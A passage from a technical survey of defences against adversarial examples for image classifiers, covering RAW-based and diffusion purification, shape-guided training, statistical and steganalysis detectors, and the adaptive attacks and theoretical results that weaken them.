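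Here e is the number of electrons released by the light, n_d and n_I are sensor noise, and e_s is the most electrons the point can hold. The gain κ scales the total, n_q is the error from converting it to a digital number, and b is the value recorded in darkness. The camera's image signal processor (ISP) then estimates the two missing colours at each point (demosaicing), corrects colour and contrast, and outputs an RGB image.

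The defence converts an incoming RGB image back to raw values and then develops it again. It has three parts:

- F, a small neural network, estimates the raw mosaic from the RGB image.
- G, a larger network, turns the mosaic back into an RGB image.
- S, a conventional software ISP, does the same job as G with hand-tuned steps.

The classifier receives a weighted average of the two results, 0.7·G(F(x′)) + 0.3·S(F(x′)). Zhang and colleagues trained F and G on 20,000 pairs of raw and finished images from a phone and a professional camera, without any adversarial images. They also trained F to recover the original raw values from copies with added Gaussian noise, so F is partly an ordinary denoiser.

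At a fixed resolution, a mosaic keeps one of the three colour values at each pixel, and demosaicing estimates the other two from neighbouring pixels. If a perturbation changes a pixel under a green filter by (+8, −8, +8), only the −8 survives. The mosaic discards two-thirds of the perturbation's values, but also two-thirds of the image's. This loss may not explain why the defence works, however, because Zhang and colleagues' raw image has twice the resolution of the RGB image. If that means twice in each direction, every RGB pixel becomes a full tile of four values, and the mosaic can hold all the values in the original. The networks would then have to remove the perturbation using what they learned about real raw images.

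Two experiments support that explanation. In the first, Zhang and colleagues trained the networks on synthetic mosaics, made by rearranging shrunken RGB images into the Bayer pattern and adding artificial noise. Accuracy under PGD at a budget of 4 was 47.3%, compared with 66.2% and 64.1% for two sets of real raw captures. All three sets used mosaics, so discarding colour values cannot explain the gap, although differences in subject matter or image quality might. In the second, the defence converted images only part of the way back to raw, and accuracy under PGD fell from 65.0% with raw values to 59.8% with demosaiced images, 55.4% with colour-balanced ones and 50.9% with gamma-corrected ones.

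The main test used ImageNet photographs and perturbations computed on ResNet-101 alone, so the attacker did not take the defence into account. The last column of the table gives the best result among six other methods, including JPEG compression and total-variation minimisation.

| Attack | RAW defence | JPEG | Total variation | Best of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, budget 4 | 58.9% | 20.7% | 40.0% | 43.9% |
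| PGD, budget 4 | 66.2% | 21.7% | 44.4% | 50.1% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L2 | 67.3% | 52.0% | 40.4% | 60.9% |
| DeepFool, L∞ | 72.0% | 53.2% | 47.7% | 76.0% |
| NewtonFool | 41.0% | 24.7% | 22.6% | 28.8% |

The RAW defence outperforms both fixed filters in every row of the results, by 15 to 44 points. As with feature squeezing, it is less effective against FGSM than against related iterative attacks. The results tables cover only attacked images, so they do not show how much the defence reduces accuracy on clean ones.

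The same networks also worked on other tasks without retraining. Under PGD at a budget of 4, segmentation mIoU on COCO was 49.6%, compared with 42.3% for the best alternative. Zhang and colleagues also report 36.2% against 27.7% for segmentation on ADE20K, and an average precision of 60.2% against 47.2% for object detection on Pascal VOC.

Zhang and colleagues included the conventional ISP, S, because an attacker cannot compute a gradient through it. They also tested their defence against BPDA, an attack that replaces such a step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Their defence's accuracy fell to 38.9%, and the other six methods fell to 6.4% or lower. They changed how their defence runs for this test, so the 38.9% comes from a slightly different system than the one in the table.

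### Attacks on camera pipelines

Felix Heide, who helped design the RAW defence, also co-wrote a study that weakens the case for relying on an ISP. In *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines*, Phan, Mannan and Heide (2021) attacked two commercial hardware ISPs whose internal workings are secret. They first trained a neural network to imitate each ISP from examples of its input and output. Even when the imitation's output looked close to the real ISP's, its gradients were often wrong for an attack, so they perturbed the images they wanted to attack, recorded what the real ISP did to them, and trained the imitation further on those results. Running PGD through the improved imitation and the classifier produced perturbations that also worked on the real hardware.

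In the first experiment, Phan and colleagues displayed 1,000 ImageNet photographs on a monitor, captured them with a camera and added the perturbation to the raw data. The attack produced the attacker's chosen label for 93.5% and 94.4% of images processed by the hardware pipelines. It also succeeded on 97.3% of images from a software pipeline that ended in a bilateral filter, so smoothing inside the camera offered no protection.

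They also targeted one camera at a time by adding a penalty to the attacker's loss for changing the output of the other pipelines, all of which used the same classifier network. Success rates on the targeted hardware were still 92.2% and 93.8%, while at most 4.8% of the perturbed images fooled any other pipeline. ISPs evidently process raw data differently enough for a perturbation to depend on those differences.

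In the second experiment, the attacker changed only the picture on the monitor, and the light passed through a real lens and sensor. The perturbations worked about 90% of the time on cameras with the intended lens and less than 10% of the time on cameras with a different lens. They had distinctive frequency patterns, which Phan and colleagues take to mean that they use the frequencies each lens transmits well.

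These attacks did not target the RAW defence, which computes its own raw values from an RGB image. For the first experiment, an attacker would also need access to the raw data, and for the second, control of a large part of the scene. But the success of the imitation ISPs shows that a step without a usable gradient does little to stop an attacker who can observe its inputs and outputs.

### Drowning the perturbation in noise

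A camera model describes how light becomes pixel values, whereas a diffusion model learns what the pictures themselves look like. It is the kind of generative model that learns to reverse a noising process, and its training images carry Gaussian noise at many strengths. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used such a model to clean images, in a method they call DiffPure. It first adds noise to the incoming image x′:

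x_noisy = √a · x′ + √(1 − a) · z

Here z is Gaussian noise, and a, between 0 and 1, sets the mix of image and noise. DiffPure then runs the learned reverse process from this noisy image until the noise is gone. The added noise is meant to hide the perturbation but leave the main shapes visible, so that the model can rebuild the detail from what it has learned about natural images. The method needs no adversarial images and no change to the classifier.

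*Diffusion models meet image counter-forensics* (2023) describes choosing the amount of noise as a difficult compromise between a long noising process, which guarantees that the perturbation is removed, and a short one, which keeps the result similar to the input.

A calculation shows how tight the compromise can be. Suppose two images are a straight-line distance d apart, and one of them, chosen at random, receives noise with standard deviation σ. Even an ideal observer who has both originals will pick the wrong one with probability Φ(−d/(2σ)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If images of two bird species differ only in a wing bar, which changes 16 pixel values by 20 each, the distance between them is 20 × √16 = 80. An FGSM perturbation with a budget of 8 on a CIFAR-10 image has a length of 8 × √3,072, or about 443. The table gives the ideal observer's error rates, ignoring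 the rescaling by √a.

| Noise σ | Which species? | Perturbed or clean? |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.3% | almost 0% |
| 40 | 16% | almost 0% |
| 80 | 31% | 0.3% |
| 443 | 46% | 31% |

Noise strong enough to hide the perturbation from this observer also reduces identification of the species almost to chance. Purification can work at moderate noise only because the diffusion model, unlike the observer, does not have the perturbation to compare against. The model treats the remains of the perturbation as more noise, while a wing bar resembles patterns in its training data. The second column also suggests how an attacker might succeed, since nearly all the information about the perturbation is still in the image at moderate noise levels.

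Some later methods guide the reverse process with the incoming image to keep the result close to it, although that image still contains the perturbation. Nguyen and Ta (2026), in *NADD*, instead add more noise, both at the start and during the reverse process, arguing that earlier purifiers used too little. They report 44.2% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack at a budget of 4, about two points above the previous best.

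Speed is also a problem. Nie and colleagues say that DiffPure is too slow for real-time tasks because its running time grows with the length of the noising process. Nguyen and Ta's method takes 1.08 seconds per ImageNet image, which is still far too slow for a self-driving car to process each frame. They report that it is 47 times faster than the leading alternative, which would therefore take about 51 seconds per image.

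Nie and colleagues also acknowledge that DiffPure cannot defend against colour corruptions. This leaves it exposed to the recolouring attacks described earlier. A photo of a red car recoloured blue is still a natural image, so the model has little to correct.

Nie and colleagues reported large gains over earlier defences with DiffPure, but its measured accuracy depends heavily on the attack. *PurSAMERE* (2026) lists DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 92.5% on clean images and 42.2% under an adaptive attack.

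### Blur, patches and distortion

Most purifiers assume that the attacker has added a small value to each pixel. *NAPPure* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2025) considers attacks that instead blur neighbouring pixels together, cover part of the image with a patch, or distort the image by moving pixels around. These changes can also be expressed as values added to the pixels, but the total change is usually large. Clean images from several classes may then be close enough for the purifier to reach from the altered image, so it can produce one from the wrong class.

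NAPPure therefore estimates the clean image x and the settings p of the attacker's transformation f together. It minimises a sum of three terms:

‖D(x + σn) − x‖² + λ₁ · φ(p) + λ₂ · ‖x_adv − f(x, p)‖²

In the first term, D is a diffusion model's denoiser and n is random noise. The term is small when x resembles the training images. The second penalises extreme settings, such as a very strong distortion. The third requires that applying the transformation to x reproduce the received image, x_adv. The method starts from x_adv and a transformation that does nothing, then adjusts x and p in turn for 500 steps.

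Nan and colleagues tested 512 images from CIFAR-10 and 512 from GTSRB, a set of small photographs of 43 types of traffic sign. They describe the attacks on each defence as white-box. The table gives accuracy on the traffic signs. NAPPure is given the type of change, while the "joint" version has to allow for all four types.

| Attack | No defence | DiffPure | NAPPure | NAPPure, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
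| Blur | 57.4% | 61.5% | 86.9% | 76.2% |
| Patch | 13.7% | 46.3% | 74.2% | 57.2% |
| Distortion | 1.6% | 21.9% | 51.4% | 37.4% |
| Addition, budget 24 | 3.1% | 60.7% | 83.2% | 66.4% |

Modelling the transformation clearly helps on traffic signs, especially when the defender knows its type. An attacker is unlikely to reveal the type, so the joint version is the fairer test. On CIFAR-10, the joint version averaged 59.7% over the four attacks and DiffPure averaged 57.8%, but with 512 images this difference could easily be due to chance.

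Some details of the set-up also favoured NAPPure. The patch was always a seven-by-seven square in the middle of the image, where the defence starts its search. In a trial with distorted signs, accuracy ranged from 4% to 57% depending on the weights λ₁ and λ₂, which Nan and colleagues chose for each experiment using attacked validation images.

### Training on shape

Li and Kainz (2026) claim that *ShapePuri* is the first defence to exceed 80% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack at a budget of 4. It scored 81.6%, and 84.1% on clean images. Although its full name is Shape Guided Purification, the method trains the classifier, which then runs alone, with no step to clean images first.

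During training, the method separates the object from its background by brightness and computes a signed distance function (SDF), which gives each pixel's distance from the object's outline, positive inside and negative outside. After scaling the distances to between −1 and 1, it combines them with the perturbed image:

x_fused = x_adv · (1 + 0.5 · SDF)

This brightens the inside of the object and darkens the background, each by up to half. A second module passes images through small filters with random settings, which makes texture a less reliable clue. The classifier learns to label five versions of every photograph: the clean and perturbed images, both after random filtering, and the fused image. Training uses the same families of attack as testing, so the method has more in common with adversarial training than with DiffPure.

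Much of ShapePuri's lead over purifiers comes from the classifier. ShapePuri reaches 81.6% with ConvNeXt-L, a large modern network, but the figures for DiffPure (73.0%) and OSCP (74.2%), a faster diffusion-based method, are for the older ResNet-50. With ResNet-50, ShapePuri scores 73.7%, about the same as both.

Shape also contributes little. Training with the random filters and no shape information gave 80.1%, 1.5 points below the full method. Li and Kainz do not list a version with neither module, so their results do not separate the effect of the modules from that of ordinary training on perturbed images. They trained on 40,000 images from ImageNet's validation set and tested on the other 10,000.

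It is unclear how strong the attack was. Li and Kainz say that the attacked and defended models share an architecture, but not whether they share trained parameters. If the perturbations came from a separately trained copy, the attacker did not have full access to the defended classifier. NADD's 44.2% was presented as a record, yet Li and Kainz list 73.0% for DiffPure on the same benchmark and dataset, with the same budget. The two figures must measure different things, most likely because one attack took account of the purifier and the other did not.

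### Random noise and chosen perturbations

A good denoiser is not automatically a good defence. Islam (2025), in *WIPUNet*, built a denoiser on ideas from particle physics, where detectors at colliders record the collision of interest together with debris from many others, known as pileup. Physicists subtract the debris using general principles, and Islam carried four of them over to images:

- The network predicts the noise and subtracts it from the input, as physicists subtract pileup while conserving momentum.
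- An extra input channel gives the noise level, much as a detector's corrections depend on the amount of pileup.
- An attention mechanism strengthens informative features and weakens diffuse ones.
- Learned resampling combines fine and coarse views of the image.

Islam added Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 images and measured the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of the restored images in decibels (dB), which rises as the average squared error falls. At a noise level of 15, WIPUNet scored 32.05 dB, compared with 31.95 dB for a standard U-Net, the kind of network it is based on. At a level of 100, it scored 22.30 dB, compared with 21.62 dB. On larger photographs, WIPUNet scored lower than the U-Net at level 15 (30.94 and 31.47 dB) but higher at level 100 (23.10 and 21.86 dB). The physics-based design therefore seems to help most when the noise is heavy. Islam presents the work as a proof of concept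 and did not test it against adversarial perturbations.

PSNR cannot show whether the denoiser would stop an attack. WIPUNet's best PSNR, 32.05 dB, corresponds to a typical error of about 6.4 per pixel value. An image perturbed by FGSM with a budget of 8 has a PSNR of about 30.1 dB before any cleaning, so WIPUNet's best output is only slightly closer to its original than an adversarial image is. But an attacker has aligned the FGSM error with the classifier's gradient, and PSNR doesn't measure the direction of an error. WIPUNet also receives the exact noise level with each test image, and an attacker would not supply anything equivalent.

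The same caution applies to a test in which Zhang and colleagues added Gaussian noise to F's estimated raw values. At the highest noise level, accuracy under PGD dropped only from 68.3% to 67.8%. This shows that the two ISPs tolerate random errors in the mosaic, but not that they tolerate errors chosen by an attacker, and Phan and colleagues' attacks on raw data are a reason to doubt that they do.

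### Details the model has to invent

When noise, blur or a patch has destroyed a detail, a restoration model can only fill it in from its training. Suppose a patch covers the first digit of a speed-limit sign, and the digit could equally well be a 3 or an 8. A network trained to minimise squared error does best by producing the average of the two, a blurred shape that is neither. A diffusion model tends to produce a sharp version of one or the other, and is wrong half the time. The sharp digit is more dangerous because the image gives a classifier or a person no sign that it is a guess. Li and Kainz similarly say that diffusion purifiers often add false textures and lose the details that distinguish closely related classes.

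Content outside the training data can cause a different error, in which the model replaces something real but unfamiliar with something it has seen before. Camera models are less prone to this error because they mainly learn relations between nearby pixels. Zhang and colleagues trained theirs on street scenes, and it still worked on ImageNet's photographs of single objects. A diffusion model also learns the content of its training images. Nan and colleagues trained a separate one for each dataset, so their test images always came from familiar categories. A model trained on 43 types of traffic sign might redraw a 44th type as one of the 43, causing an error even when no one has attacked the image.

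## Detectors against attackers who know the statistic

The detectors based on local structure caught most perturbations that were not designed to evade them. An adaptive attacker who knows what a detector measures can look for a perturbation that fools the classifier without changing the measurement. Sceptics argue that such perturbations nearly always exist, because an image has far more pixel values than a detector has statistics.

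### The argument by counting

Suppose a detector uses 18 statistics, s₁ to s₁₈, on CIFAR-10 images, as the scene-statistics detector does. A small perturbation δ changes each statistic by approximately

sᵢ(x + δ) − sᵢ(x) ≈ ∇sᵢ(x) · δ

To keep all 18 statistics fixed under this first-order approximation, the attacker needs ∇sᵢ(x) · δ = 0 for every i. Each equation removes at most one of the 3,072 independent directions in which the image can move, so at least 3,054 remain. If the gradient of the classifier's loss pointed in a random direction relative to the gradients of the 18 statistics, the equations would remove on average 18/3,072, or 0.6%, of its squared length. For a perturbation of a given L2 length, the attacker would lose about 0.3% of the achievable rise in the loss.

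The random direction is an assumption. If the loss gradient lay entirely within the 18 forbidden directions, the other 3,054 would be useless to the attacker, at least to first order. Mądry and colleagues found that one image has many nearly perpendicular perturbations that do similar damage, which makes such a complete overlap unlikely.

The approximation is also local, and it fails where these detectors are most sensitive. In a perfectly flat patch of sky, the variance is 0, its lowest possible value, so its gradient is also 0 and the equation rules out no perturbations. But changing half the pixels by +8 and half by −8 raises the variance to 64. The variance stays at 0 only if every pixel changes by the same amount, so in a greyscale patch of 49 pixels, keeping this one statistic fixed removes 48 of the 49 directions. Statistics computed over a whole photograph are rarely at such an extreme,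 and an attacker can avoid flat areas and perturb textured ones, such as gravel.

Some statistics do not change smoothly. SPAM, the smaller set of steganalysis features, rounds the differences between pixels and counts them. The counts stay the same until a difference crosses a rounding boundary, and then they jump. The gradient is therefore zero or undefined, and gives the attacker no direction to follow.

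Nor does the number of free directions show how much damage fits within the budget. With no detector to evade, an attacker with an L∞ budget of ε can raise the linearised loss by ε‖g‖₁, where g is the loss gradient and ‖g‖₁ is the sum of its absolute values. With the 18 equations in force, the largest possible rise is

ε · min over λ of ‖g − Σ λᵢ∇sᵢ‖₁

This is the budget times the part of g that no combination of the statistics' gradients can reproduce. It could be almost as large as before or close to zero.

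The argument weakens further as the number of statistics grows. The Spatial Rich Model has 34,671 features, and a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 pixel values, so holding every feature constant could remove up to 23% of the directions. CIFAR-10 images have fewer pixel values than the model has features, so the same constraint could remove all of them.

But attackers rarely need to control every feature, because a detector combines its features into a single suspicion score and the attacker only has to keep that score below the alarm threshold. If the score has a usable gradient, holding it steady rules out only one direction of change to the image, however many features contribute to the score. Whether a perturbation within the budget can then fool the classifier has to be tested experimentally.

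### The study of ten detectors

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They first used their own L2 attack against the classifier alone, and six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had believed. They then wrote a loss for each detector that was low only when an image both fooled the classifier and passed as clean, and with these losses they could evade all ten.

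A detector can still have some value if it forces the attacker to make larger changes, so they recorded the average L2 size of the perturbations. The table gives some of the results.

| Detector | Dataset | Caught when not evading | Perturbation, no detector | Perturbation, evading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class in the classifier | MNIST | 98.5% | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate detection network | MNIST | 98% | 2.05 | 2.31 |
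| Network reading the classifier's inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 81% (28% false positives) | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Disagreement under dropout | MNIST | 75% | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Disagreement under dropout | CIFAR-10 | 95% | about 0.2 | 1.1 |

The dropout detector runs the classifier 30 times with different random units switched off, and flags an image if the answers disagree. It was the hardest detector to evade on CIFAR-10, where attackers had to make changes about five times as large, though still invisible. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack failed because the detector still caught 60% of the images. They traced the failure to a loss whose size varied too much for the search to work, and an attack with a better loss succeeded 98% of the time. A detector may therefore withstand an adaptive attack only because the attack was poorly designed.

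The study also attributes the success of Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector on MNIST to the black borders around the digits. The detector measures low-ranked principal components, which consist mainly of border pixels, and the last 74 of the 784 components hold less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance. On CIFAR-10, which has no such border, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between clean images and their nearest adversarial neighbours. Hendrycks and Gimpel had reported an AUC of 92.8% for iterated attacks there, probably because those attacks made larger changes.

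Hendrycks and Gimpel had also failed to produce any MNIST digit that evaded their detector. Carlini and Wagner succeeded by perturbing only the high-ranked components, which the detector does not measure.

A related defence passes only the highest-ranked components to the classifier, so an attacker can't exploit the others. Keeping 25 of the 784 components removed 97% of the directions, but the attack still worked. Against a simple network, it needed changes nearly three times as large as when the network received all 784 components. The restriction added no robustness to a convolutional network, the usual type for images. Digits differ most along the 25 remaining directions, so these directions matter to any digit classifier. It is therefore risky to rely on a large feature set, such as the Spatial Rich Model, to protect a classifier just by limiting the directions an attacker can use.

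### Comparing sets of images

One of the ten detectors tests whether a whole set of images comes from the same distribution as clean ones. Its measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are clean images, y and y′ are suspect ones, and E is an average. The kernel k measures the similarity of two images, for example from 1 for identical images down towards 0. If similarity averages 0.5 within each set and 0.4 between the sets, MMD² is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.8 = 0.2. It is 0 when the two distributions are the same. To decide whether a measured value is too large to be chance, the defender pools the images, splits them at random many times, recomputes MMD² for each split, and checks whether the measured value exceeds, say, 95% of the recomputed ones.

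Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, reported that 50 adversarial inputs were often enough for this test in experiments on handwritten digits, Android malware and medical data. They also argued that adversarial inputs must differ statistically from ordinary ones, because the classifier would label them correctly if they followed the distribution it had learned. But the classifier also mislabels some ordinary inputs, and their argument puts no limit on how small the difference can be or how many images a defender would need to detect it.

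Carlini and Wagner repeated the test with images from their own attack. The test found no significant difference with 100 images, and none on CIFAR-10 even with all 10,000 test images, although they had not tried to evade it. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that optimisation-based attacks defeat their approach.

From this, Carlini and Wagner inferred that statistical tests would need significant modification to detect adversarial examples. From the whole study, they concluded that no known intrinsic property separates these images from natural ones. Both conclusions go beyond the evidence from the ten detectors, which included neither steganalysis features nor scene statistics. Liu and colleagues later used the Spatial Rich Model to detect 90.9% of images made with the Carlini-Wagner attack, so the attack did leave a measurable trace when the attacker made no attempt to hide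 it.

### The attack on SPAM

Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) attacked the SPAM detector on ImageNet in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*. Earlier adaptive attacks combined the classifier's loss and the detector's score using a fixed weight. Bryniarski and colleagues observed that such a search often wastes its budget, for example by evading the detector by a wide margin while the classifier still gives the right answer. At each step, their method works on whichever goal it has not yet met and removes the part of the step that would disturb the other. This illustrates the counting argument, since each score removes one direction from those available to the attacker. To get past the rounding in SPAM, they replaced its counts with an approximation that has a gradient.

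An attack succeeded if the image received a label chosen at random beforehand and also passed the detector.

| Budget (0 to 255 scale) | Success at 5% false positives | Success at 50% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| about 2.6 | 98.8% | 54% |
| about 8 | 100% | 62% |

At the usual threshold, the detector caught at most 1.2% of the perturbed images. When the attacker ignored SPAM features, they had caught about 94% of images perturbed with a budget of 2. The last column uses a threshold that flags half of all clean photographs, and at the smaller budget the detector also flagged about half of the perturbed images. The attack could hide its trace but had trouble making an image look cleaner than the original. Against three other detectors, which monitor the classifier's behaviour instead of the pixels, the better version of the attack had a success rate between 86.5% and 98.4% even at this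 threshold, with a budget of 8.

Bryniarski and colleagues attacked a modified version of Liu and colleagues' steganalysis defence. They replaced its ensemble of linear discriminants with a small neural network, so they showed that an attacker can evade the features but did not show that one can evade the original ensemble. Their formula also relates each pixel difference to one earlier difference, where Liu and colleagues used two, which gives 98 features instead of 686.

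They did not test the Spatial Rich Model because they considered its benefit marginal. That is fair for FGSM but not for the Carlini-Wagner attack, where its larger feature set had raised Liu and colleagues' detection rate by 23 points and cut false positives by more than half.

### Attackers who borrow from steganography

Bonnet and colleagues came closer to testing the Rich Model, using an attacker who needs no access to the detector. People who hide messages in images often cannot inspect the detector they face, so they estimate from the image alone how noticeable each change would be, and an attacker can use the same estimates.

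Bonnet and colleagues first trained detectors on 15,651 pairs of clean and FGSM-perturbed ImageNet photographs and set their thresholds to flag 5% of clean images. The strongest detector was SRNet, a deep network designed for steganalysis, which caught 93.3% of images from the L2 version of PGD. That attack fooled the classifier, EfficientNet-b0, on 88.0% of photographs, but it both fooled the classifier and escaped detection on only 5.9%. The Spatial Rich Model, computed on luminance, caught 65.0% of the same images. Bonnet and colleagues could not reproduce Liu and colleagues' much better results, and they suggest that finer attacks or the rounding to whole numbers may explain the gap.

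That rounding gives the steganographic attacker an advantage, because a change of 0.4 has to become 0 or 1. The attacker picks the combination of whole-number changes that looks least conspicuous and still fools the classifier. The table shows the share of images each detector caught.

| Method of choosing the changes | L2 size | Colour Rich Model | SRNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small total change | 84 | 81.2% | 93.3% |
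| HILL | 93 | 74.8% | 86.1% |
| MiPod | 100 | 74.9% | 84.0% |
| GINA, two options per value | 168 | 5.4% | 44.2% |
| GINA, four options per value | 232 | 3.8% | 20.7% |

HILL and MiPod steer changes into textured areas, which helped the attacker only a little. GINA also favours changes in the same direction as those already made in neighbouring pixels and other colour channels. If two neighbouring sky pixels of value 100 both become 101, the difference between them is still 0, but if one becomes 101 and the other 99, they differ by 2. The steep drop in the last two rows suggests that the detectors rely heavily on disagreement between neighbouring pixels and between colour channels.

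The attacker has to use a larger perturbation, but it is still not visible. An L2 size of 232 over 150,528 pixel values is a typical change of 0.6 per value on the scale of 0 to 255. With this perturbation, the share of photographs that beat both EfficientNet-b0 and SRNet rises from 5.9% to 69.9%. The colour version of the Rich Model, which has 18,157 features, flags these images slightly less often than clean ones.

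Bonnet and colleagues left the detectors unchanged and named retraining on the new images as future work. Retraining might well restore much of the detection rate, until an attacker used the retrained detector's gradient to evade it.

### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

Florian Tramèr's *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) as Hard as Classifying Them* (2022) gives a more general reason to doubt new detectors than the failure of earlier ones, which does not prove that the next will break. Anyone with a detector robust at distance ε can use it to build a classifier robust at distance ε/2, though the classifier may be too slow to be practical.

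A system counts as robust here only if it accepts the clean image x and labels it correctly. It must also either raise an alarm or give the correct label for every image within ε of x.

The new classifier labels an image z by searching everything within ε/2 of z for an image that the detector accepts, and returning that image's label. Suppose z is a perturbed copy of x, at most ε/2 away. The search will find an image, because x is in range and the detector accepts it. Any accepted image u it finds is within ε/2 of z, and therefore within ε of x. Since the detector accepted u, the label of u must be correct.

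Conversely, a similar construction turns a classifier that is robust at ε/2 into a detector that is robust at ε. The detector accepts an image only if the classifier gives the same label to everything within ε/2 of it. Any image u within ε of a clean image x has a point halfway to x that is within ε/2 of both. The classifier labels that halfway point correctly, so if it gives everything within ε/2 of u the same label, that label is correct. If computation time is ignored, robust detection at ε is therefore equivalent to robust classification at ε/2.

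The result is therefore useful for checking published claims. On CIFAR-10, Kherchouche and colleagues' detector caught every PGD image at a budget of just under 8, with 2.0% false positives, and they report that their defended system is 98.5% accurate on clean images. If the detector did as well against every possible perturbation of that size, a classifier would have to exist that is about 96.5% accurate at a budget of just under 4. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist attacks was only 87.3% accurate with no attack. An improvement that large is possible, but more likely the PGD attack did not search for the perturbations that the detector would miss.

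Tramèr's result leaves defenders several options. At a budget of 4, each pixel value has up to nine possible settings, so the search would cover about 10²⁹³¹ images. A fast robust detector could therefore exist even if no fast robust classifier does. A detector might also have blind spots that no attacker can find in practice. At very small budgets, the classifier that a detector implies may be unremarkable. The result covers only detectors that judge single images, so it does not exclude a system that detects attacks from many images together.

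### Judging a batch by its spread

Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, accept that detecting single adversarial images is nearly as hard as classifying them robustly, and return to testing batches. Earlier work had made MMD more useful by applying it to the classifier's internal features instead of raw pixels. In their tests with PGD at a budget of 4, such a test flagged 83.2% of batches of 50 adversarial images but only 29.2% of batches of 10. Zhou and colleagues attribute this weakness to MMD's focus on where a set of features is centred, since adversarial images also differ in how widely their features spread and how steady they are.

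Their detector, USAD (uncertainty-aware statistical adversarial detection), therefore combines two other measures. Variance discrepancy starts from the spread of a set,

V = E[k(f(x), f(x))] − E[k(f(x), f(x′))]

where f gives the features of an image. With a Gaussian kernel the first term is 1, so if clean images have an average similarity of 0.5 and the batch has one of 0.7, their spreads are 0.5 and 0.3. The discrepancy is the squared difference, 0.04. Perturbation-based covariance discrepancy adds random noise to each image several times, records how its features vary together, and uses MMD to compare these patterns with those of clean images.

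Zhou and colleagues prove that the false alarm rate stays at or below the level the defender chooses, provided that the reference images represent normal traffic. They also prove that detection becomes certain as the sets grow, if the batch differs from clean data in either measured quantity. An adaptive attacker would try to remove those differences. The theorems set no lower limit on what would remain, so the case for USAD against such attackers rests on experiments.

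In the experiment, PGD raised the classifier's loss while reducing whichever measure the defender used. The classifier was a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the budget was 4, and every image in the batch was adversarial. The table gives the share of batches that triggered the alarm.

| Measure | Attack | 10 images | 20 images | 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | ordinary | 100% | 100% | 100% |
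| Variance | adaptive | 18.6% | 32.6% | 61.4% |
| Covariance | ordinary | 48.6% | 82.8% | 100% |
| Covariance | adaptive | 38.8% | 71.4% | 91.4% |
| Both (USAD) | ordinary | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Both (USAD) | adaptive | 81.8% | 99.8% | 100% |

Variance discrepancy appeared to be a perfect detector until the attacker took it into account. The combination was far more robust than either measure alone, which is encouraging, but a single adaptive attack is weak evidence. The combined score multiplies the two measures by weights estimated from clean data, which could give it the kind of uneven scale that undermined Carlini and Wagner's first attack on dropout. An attack that handles the classifier and the detector in separate steps, as Bryniarski and colleagues' attack does, would be a harder test.

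An attacker can also dilute the batch with clean images. When 40 of 50 images were clean, USAD flagged only 35.0% of batches, even under ordinary PGD, while variance discrepancy alone flagged 77.8%. An attacker who needs just one misclassified image can hide it among far more than 40 clean ones. USAD suits a service that expects a stream of attacks, and Zhou and colleagues present it as a monitor that triggers slower defences or a human check. They warn that harmless changes in the traffic could also trigger it.

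### Quantisation with a secret key

In *Provable Adversarial Detection*, Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026) return to single images and claim the first rigorous theory of when detection must succeed. Their detector rounds each pixel value to a nearby prime number. For example, it treats 0.38 as 38, which lies between the primes 37 and 41, and a secret bit for that pixel decides whether the value becomes 0.37 or 0.41. The detector then finds the image's nearest neighbours twice, once among the classifier's features and once among the rounded images. A perturbation should move the image towards the wrong class in the features but hardly at all in the rounded pixels. The detector measures this mismatch with the Gromov-Wasserstein distance, which compares two groups of points using the distances within each group. An SVM uses six such numbers to decide whether the image is adversarial.

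On CIFAR-10, Kaul and colleagues report accuracy above 95% against 12 of 13 types of defence-unaware attack and 85.7% against the other, Gaussian blur. Under adaptive attack, they report detection of 84% to 90% on CIFAR-10 and two sets of small greyscale images. They call this attack white-box, but the attacker knew only the design and had to guess the secret bits. They give no figure for an attacker who has the key.

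Relying on a secret key is normal in cryptography, but this key may hide very little. In the paper's numerical examples with four decimal places, neighbouring primes are at most 36 apart, so rounding moves a pixel value by less than 0.0036, which is smaller than one level of an 8-bit image (0.0039). An attacker who ignored the key and worked with the plain pixels would have almost the same image as the defender. If the experiments used this resolution, secrecy would contribute little to the 84% to 90% result, and a stronger attack might lower it without the key.

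The central guarantee is a lower limit on the mismatch for a perturbed image, which holds with high probability:

GW² ≥ 2θ(1 − θ) · max(γ − D, 0)²

Here γ is the gap in feature space between the image's nearer and farther neighbours, θ is the share of neighbours that are farther, and D is the largest distance between its neighbours among the rounded images. If γ is no larger than D, the lower limit is 0, which every squared distance satisfies. The theorem that separates clean from adversarial scores has the same weakness, because its margin becomes 0 whenever the limits for the two groups overlap. Fooling a classifier does not require γ to exceed D, so the guarantee does not cover an attacker who keeps γ at or below D.

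The theorem may not cover ordinary attacks either. Kaul and colleagues illustrate it with a measured gap of 3.567. If this gap comes from CIFAR-10, their default dataset, the limit exceeds 0 only when D is below 3.567. Two images with 3,072 values between 0 and 1 are that close only if their values typically differ by less than 0.064, or about 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. Different photographs usually differ by more, so the high accuracy on ordinary attacks would be an experimental finding that the theorem does not explain.

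Kaul and colleagues state that their theorems are local and rest on assumptions about how features respond to a perturbation. They also acknowledge that the detector is weaker against low-frequency changes, such as blur, which an attacker can make deliberately.

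## Denoisers against attackers who know the denoiser

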